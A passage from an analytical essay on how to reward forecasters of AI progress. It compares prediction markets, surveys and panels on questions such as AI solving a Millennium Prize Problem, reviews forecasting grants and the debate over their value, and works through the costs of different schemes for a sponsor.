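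| Kalshi, before 2030 | Early 2026 | 33% | The Clay Institute awards a prize to anyone |

Forecasters with four different kinds of reward gave answers within 13 percentage points of one another. If all four questions resolve Yes, Kalshi's traders will have the best score and LEAP's experts the worst, but Kalshi's contract allowed human solutions and its price was months more recent.

Differences within a single platform were larger. When Manifold's yes-or-no market stood at 31%, another market by the same user, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029 on nearly identical terms. A trader could have bought Yes in the first market for 31 and No on those years in the second for 45, and collected 100 almost whatever happened. The play-money profit was evidently too small to attract anyone.

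Metaculus had a similar mismatch. Its forecasters expected the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved, by anyone, in September 2031, with less than a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028. Yet when *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* closed, its 182 forecasters put the chance at 58%. The crowds were different and may have forecast at different times, but a sponsor would have formed a very different view depending on which question it relied on. On *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, which isinlor wrote in 2020, 230 people put the chance at 38%.

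Real money didn't remove such anomalies. Kalshi's Yes contract for an award before 2027 cost 6 cents, although the two-year rule made one almost impossible. Traders had little reason to correct this, since a No contract cost 97 cents and would have earned only 3% in about ten months. The Yes contract for an award before 2028 cost 16 cents, which was also far too high because a solution would have needed to be in print by the end of 2025. Betting against it would have earned about 16% in less than two years, so a lack of traders probably explains the price much better than locked-up money does. Octagon AI counted only 5,537 contracts traded, and in one week of February the price went from 12 cents to 40 and back to 16, although nobody had published an accepted solution.

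A trader who had known in February that AI would solve Navier–Stokes in September would still have lost money by buying either of these contracts and holding it to the end. The 33-cent contract for an award before 2030 might pay, but only if the Clay Institute acts soon after the two-year waiting period ends.

Some platforms asked about only one company. In Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, traders bet on whether the team that Hassabis seemed to have in mind would publish a solution. The price fell from 22% in December 2025 to 13% in March 2026. Traders were right to grow more doubtful of that team, but anyone who took the falling price as evidence that AI would not solve the problem would have been wrong within six months.

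Human involvement could also cause disputes in markets that require AI to work alone. According to Daily Baltic, OpenAI's mathematicians coordinated the agents but didn't contribute as subject experts. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), however, notes that OpenAI's paper describes the result as the work of mathematicians and AI models together. Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, both mathematicians, had been working on related problems for almost a year with heavy use of AI, and Buckmaster says OpenAI started only after information about their work had reached it. Manifold's rules bar people from adding new mathematical insight, so a dispute about credit could affect who gets paid. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* doesn't require recognition by the Clay Institute, so it at least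 avoids that long wait.

### Why the rewards can't take the credit

These results are not enough to rank the schemes. Forecasts in the AI Digest survey, which had a leaderboard, were close on most benchmarks, while those made for Hypermind's prizes and the 2022 tournament's accuracy rewards missed by a lot. But the AI Digest respondents were forecasting one year ahead, and the tournament's participants up to three. The AI Digest respondents had also chosen to take a survey about AI, and most of them already expected rapid progress. Such people will look accurate under any reward in years when AI improves quickly. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same survey might have looked less accurate than the tournament.

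Comparisons within a project are more informative because everyone faced the same rewards. They show that what people knew and believed still made a large difference to their forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave Olympiad gold almost four times the probability that superforecasters did. In LEAP, Mayland's probability for the 2030 Millennium question was about twice the median of his fellow superforecasters, largely because he put more weight on one public statement.

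A good record on benchmarks may not carry over to other questions about AI. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that some people earned their reputations by taking trends in AI capabilities seriously, and that politics, the economy and culture will matter more from now on. The AI Digest results fit this, since respondents were much better at forecasting benchmarks than revenue or public opinion.

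### An experiment that would separate rewards from people

None of these projects assigned rewards at random. Murphy and colleagues support LEAP's use of scoring rules by citing the 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring. That experiment did assign rewards at random, but its questions all resolved within weeks, and none was about AI.

A comparable experiment on AI would recruit both AI researchers and experienced forecasters and randomly assign each person one of five rewards: a flat fee, a fee plus payment by log score, a place on a public leaderboard, trading profits in a subsidised market, or payment by reciprocal scoring. The average payment would be the same in every group except the leaderboard group, which would receive the flat fee as well. Everyone would see the same background material and answer the same questions on the same days. Traders would also state their probabilities, so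 that the experimenters could combine every group's answers by the same formula. Each question about an achievement would come in two versions, one on whether AI had done it and one on whether an official body had recognised it.

The main obstacle is that there are too few questions. Even with 113 questions, Dana and colleagues couldn't rule out chance as the cause of a 0.017 difference in Brier score. If AI questions were equally noisy, researchers would need about 430 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. At LEAP's pace of five or six questions a month, that would take more than six years, and longer if the questions tend to resolve the same way.

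Researchers could test within a day how people respond to evidence, whether or not a capability jump ever came. They could give a few randomly chosen members of each group a relevant fact that the others don't have, such as an unpublished benchmark result, and measure how far those members' forecasts move. If reciprocal scoring makes people hide what they think others don't know, the forecasts of people paid that way should move less than those of people paid by log score.

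## What this implies for funding AI forecasting

Nobody has yet run an experiment to find out which reward works best, so funders have to rely on theory and a short record. In 2026, funders argued about whether forecasting deserves charitable money at all, after one of the field's main backers closed its forecasting fund.

### Who has paid

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, gave Metaculus $11.25 million in three grants to develop its platform, according to *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $6.3 million over three years. In February 2025 it added $10.1 million, partly for work on early warning signs of catastrophe, according to *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. Another $1.1 million, for a panel of AI experts, came from the funder's AI risk programme rather than its forecasting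 programme.

It also backed a crowd-forecasting site for US policymakers. The site began as CSET-Foretell, one of the three platforms that Sempere and Lawsen audited. In 2022 it became INFER, run by a University of Maryland laboratory with what RAND, a policy research organisation, describes as seed funding from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms* gives the laboratory's grant as about $8 million. RAND relaunched the site in September 2024. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* lists a $3.4 million gift for a forecasting platform a month earlier. RAND hoped to build the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on US policy questions (RAND, 2024). The programme has since ended, and RAND now keeps the site as a read-only archive.

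These grants come to about $40 million. In early 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered another $8–10 million for AI tools that would improve forecasting and reasoning, with a typical grant of $100,000 to $1 million. On 25 February, less than three weeks after applications closed, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March. Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either notice. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. As a result, forecasting projects probably now have to compete with other AI safety projects as well as with each other.

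The US government has also sponsored forecasting. Besides the ACE tournaments, IARPA paid for SciCast, which collected public forecasts on hundreds of events in science and technology. In 2018, IARPA awarded the defence contractor Raytheon BBN $14.5 million for work on a later forecasting competition, according to Intelligence Community News. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that the intelligence agencies funded good research but have struggled to use it in decisions, largely because of internal politics. It recommends a new crowd-forecasting programme to complement traditional analysis.

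### Whether the money did any good

The sharpest criticism came from a trader who had ranked first on Manifold for about a year. He estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, had spent close to $100 million on forecasting. He could not point to a single decision that was demonstrably better as a result, whereas malaria charities can estimate how many lives they have saved and animal welfare groups can count the hens that no longer live in cages. He also argued that if forecasts were useful, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to subsidies for markets on important questions, but most of it has gone to platforms and tools. He suspects that people in the movement keep funding forecasting because they enjoy it.

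The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of its influence is confidential. He said the institute has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and advised senior US national security officials. He would compare it with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also diffuse and hard to measure. He also argued that prediction markets give people poor incentives to forecast distant or improbable events and discourage them from explaining their reasoning. He thinks it is often more useful to pay experts and skilled forecasters directly.

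He is right about distant events, because a trader has to lock up money for years. He is half right about improbable events, because markets pay very little for showing that a 3% chance is really 1% but can pay well for showing that it is really 20%. He also acknowledges a weakness in his case for direct payment, which is that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress even when paid. He hopes to use LEAP to identify the people who forecast AI best.

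Both men have something at stake. The institute's head is defending the kind of grant that pays for his organisation. The trader would gain status if people valued forecasting more, so his conclusion goes against his interests. A third critic, Sempere (2026), lost money when the programme ended. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, he writes that prediction markets have trouble connecting to real decisions and risk turning into casinos, and that he feels freer to speak because a grant related to his newsletter won't be renewed.

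Outsiders can't use the confidential evidence to settle the matter. The institute has shown its case studies to its funders, who are better placed to judge, but it could still be wrong about how much it changed. A forecast can also influence a decision without improving it. One reader of the exchange worried that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had made AI companies' policies worse. The clearest public example of influence is a modest one involving a funder of the institute. The 2022 tournament helped persuade Open Philanthropy to request proposals for better AI benchmarks, partly because the participants expected AI to master most existing ones within a few years.

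Another defence is that leaderboards help employers find talented people, and several successful forecasters have gone on to do well-known work on AI. They might have done that work without the leaderboards, so their careers are weak evidence that running a platform is worth millions.

The founder of the company that built RAND's site has sold forecasting software since 2006, to more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks. He says clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored forecasts that didn't suit them, never because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. He has an obvious interest in saying that his product worked. But if he is even roughly right, a sponsor who spends everything on better incentives for forecasters is working on a smaller problem than getting employees to take part and managers to use the forecasts.

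The trader's test is fair, and nothing on the public record clearly passes it. This weakens the case for funding additional general-purpose platforms more than the case for funding particular forecasts that someone has promised to use.

### What $50,000 buys

Suppose a sponsor wants to know whether some capability jump will happen within a year. She opens a subsidised market at 3% and is prepared to lose up to $50,000. She therefore sets b, which controls the size of the stakes, at about $14,260. She will probably spend much less than $50,000. If the jump doesn't happen, she loses at most $434, and if 3% is the right probability, her expected loss is at most about $1,900.

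A trader then works out that the true chance is 1%. He expects to earn about $131 by correcting the price, but he has to stake $15,665 and gains only $291 if the jump doesn't happen. In a savings account at 4%, the same money would earn $627 over the year. Unless the exchange pays interest on his position, he should leave the price where it is.

A trader who finds that the true chance is 20% is in a much better position. She can raise the price to that level by staking $2,747, and she expects a profit of $3,212. That is a good return even if the contract runs for five years.

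The sponsor could instead pay 20 people $500 each, which is about what LEAP pays an expert for three surveys. Or she could offer the same $10,000 as a prize, awarded by a lottery weighted by accuracy so that entrants have no reason to round their forecasts down to 0%.

AI forecasts cost far less than human ones. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for one that took five minutes, and says a team of human superforecasters would need weeks of work and tens of thousands of dollars. At $8 per forecast, asking 100 questions a month for a year would cost a sponsor $9,600.

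The table compares the options. The last two columns show how much more a person expects to earn by finding the true probability than by accepting the sponsor's 3%.

| | Money committed | What the sponsor gets | If the truth is 1% | If the truth is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised market | $50,000 in reserve | A price that anyone can correct | $131 | $3,212 |
| Panel of 20 | $10,000 | 20 estimates, with reasons | $0 | $0 |
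| Prize lottery, 20 entrants | $10,000 | 20 estimates | $0.20 | $14.45 |
| AI forecasts | $10,000 | 1,250 forecasts | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The correct answer may be worth far more to the sponsor than to any of these people. Suppose she can spend $1 million on a precaution that would prevent $50 million of damage if the jump happened. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of a jump is above 2%. If she believes the chance is 3%, she buys it, but if the true chance is 1%, she wastes $500,000 on average. The market offers $131 for the information that would save her this money. She would do better to hire someone to study the question for a few weeks, at a fee that reflects what the answer is worth to her. If she would act the same way at 1% and at 3%, she shouldn't pay anyone to find out which is right.

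The 1,250 AI forecasts can share the same errors, so they don't count as 1,250 independent opinions. Astral Codex Ten got forecasts of 7% and 8.8% from two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. A human superforecaster said 5–10%. This agreement is reassuring if it comes from good reasoning, but it could also come from shared sources and assumptions. Asking one system a thousand times won't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. Repetition is more useful for checking whether a system's forecasts are consistent, for instance whether the chance of a jump by 2030 comes out lower than the chance by 2035.

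### Which scheme suits which question

No study has compared these schemes across different kinds of AI question, so the matches below between schemes and questions are inferences from theory and from results on other topics.

For benchmark scores due within a year, the argument favours an open contest with many questions, supplemented by AI forecasts. Forecasters learn the results quickly and can start from past trends. They should give a probability distribution for each score, because a single best guess doesn't show how likely a jump is. The sponsor should pay forecasters in proportion to their scores under a proper scoring rule, rather than give all the money to the winner. This needn't cost much. According to Metaculus, its autumn 2026 Cup runs for four months with a prize pool of $5,000, although that excludes the cost of the platform. Bots can also enter, and de Neufville found that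 they held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in late August.

The sponsor would quite likely get a reasonable forecast of ordinary progress and a record of who forecasts it well, given how well the AI Digest respondents predicted benchmark results. It is much less certain that prize money would improve the forecasts, since those respondents forecast well while competing only for a place on a leaderboard.

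For a dated milestone some years away, such as AI solving a named problem by 2031, the sponsor should pay a panel a flat fee upfront and subsidise a market alongside it. Half the panel might be AI researchers and half proven forecasters, chosen partly by their results on the one-year questions. The market is for anyone outside the panel who thinks its estimate is far too low. The sponsor should ask separately whether AI will reach the milestone and whether an official body will recognise it, and should look for an exchange that pays interest on positions. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so to subsidise a market there, the sponsor would have to post her own offers to sell Yes contracts at a range of prices.

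Five rounds of the panel, at $10,000 each, would cost as much as the market's whole reserve and would show how opinion changes and why. The panel's forecasts would be only moderately trustworthy, because LEAP's similar panel has proved too cautious about several AI milestones. The market may also attract no traders, least of all employees of the AI companies.

Rewards for forecasting catastrophes can't depend on the outcome, so the sponsor has to pay a fixed fee in advance. The institute's head says forecasts are most useful alongside in-depth research, ideally by several experts who disagree, and for catastrophes the research probably matters more than the forecasts. A sponsor with $50,000 might spend $40,000 on two opposing reports and pay a panel $10,000 to read them, estimate the risk in odds instead of percentages, and say which argument influenced them. She could add reciprocal questions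 to see who understands the other side, but shouldn't tie the main estimate to them. Asking about warning signs that could appear within a year or two would also help.

Markets and accuracy bonuses are almost certainly the wrong tools for forecasting rare technological events. A funder who paid for a panel would come away with a clearer idea of why people disagree, but the panel's median could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and nobody would be able to tell.

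Forecasting the effects of a policy raises a different problem. One market can take bets on the number of AI accidents if a safety law passes, and another can take bets on the number if it fails, with refunds for bets whose condition isn't met. But the gap between the two prices may not be the effect of the law, because legislators are more likely to pass it if they see danger. Suppose the law would halve the chance of a serious accident, from 20% to 10% if AI is dangerous and from 4% to 2% if it isn't. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that AI is dangerous if the law passes and a 20% chance if it fails. Perfectly accurate markets would then show an 8.4% risk with the law and 7.2% without it, and a reader who took the gap as the law's effect would wrongly conclude that the law causes accidents.

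Randomised trials avoid this because chance decides who gets the policy. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* will offer $500,000 in a pilot contest to forecast the results of social science trials, with more than $1 million to follow. Registration should open in December 2026. Entrants will see each trial's analysis plan and submit forecasts by March 2027, and most of the results should arrive later that year. Where a trial exists, a contest like this is the best choice, and its results will show how well anyone can predict the effects of policies.

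Few AI policies will have such a trial. For the rest, the argument supports asking two separate panels to estimate the effect directly and paying them by reciprocal scoring, as in the study of COVID-19 policies. Two panels of ten people, paid $500 each, would cost $10,000. They would probably produce a useful ranking of the options, since the COVID-19 teams largely agreed on theirs, but there is little reason to rely on the size of the estimated effects. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI forecaster could also answer the causal question as the sponsor means it, without looking for loopholes in the wording, but nobody could score that answer either.

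### Tying a forecast to a decision

To keep managers from ignoring forecasts, the software founder proposes that they agree in advance how a forecast will change what they do. For example, a sponsor might announce that she will buy the $1 million precaution if the estimate goes above 2%. This would also answer the trader's criticism, because anyone could later check whether the forecast had changed the decision.

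But committing in advance to act on a forecast gives people a new reason to distort it. If the true chance is 1% and the market price is correct, someone who wants the precaution can push the price up to 3% at an expected cost of $131. Another trader would expect to earn the same amount by pushing it back, which may not be enough to justify the effort. In the prize lottery, an entrant who reports 3% instead of 1% gives up 20 cents. When the probability is near zero, the rewards for accuracy and the penalties for manipulation are both small. A sponsor who commits in advance would do better to use the median forecast of a panel whose members have no stake in the decision, and to treat a jump in the market price as a reason to ask the panel again. One person can hardly move the panel's median.
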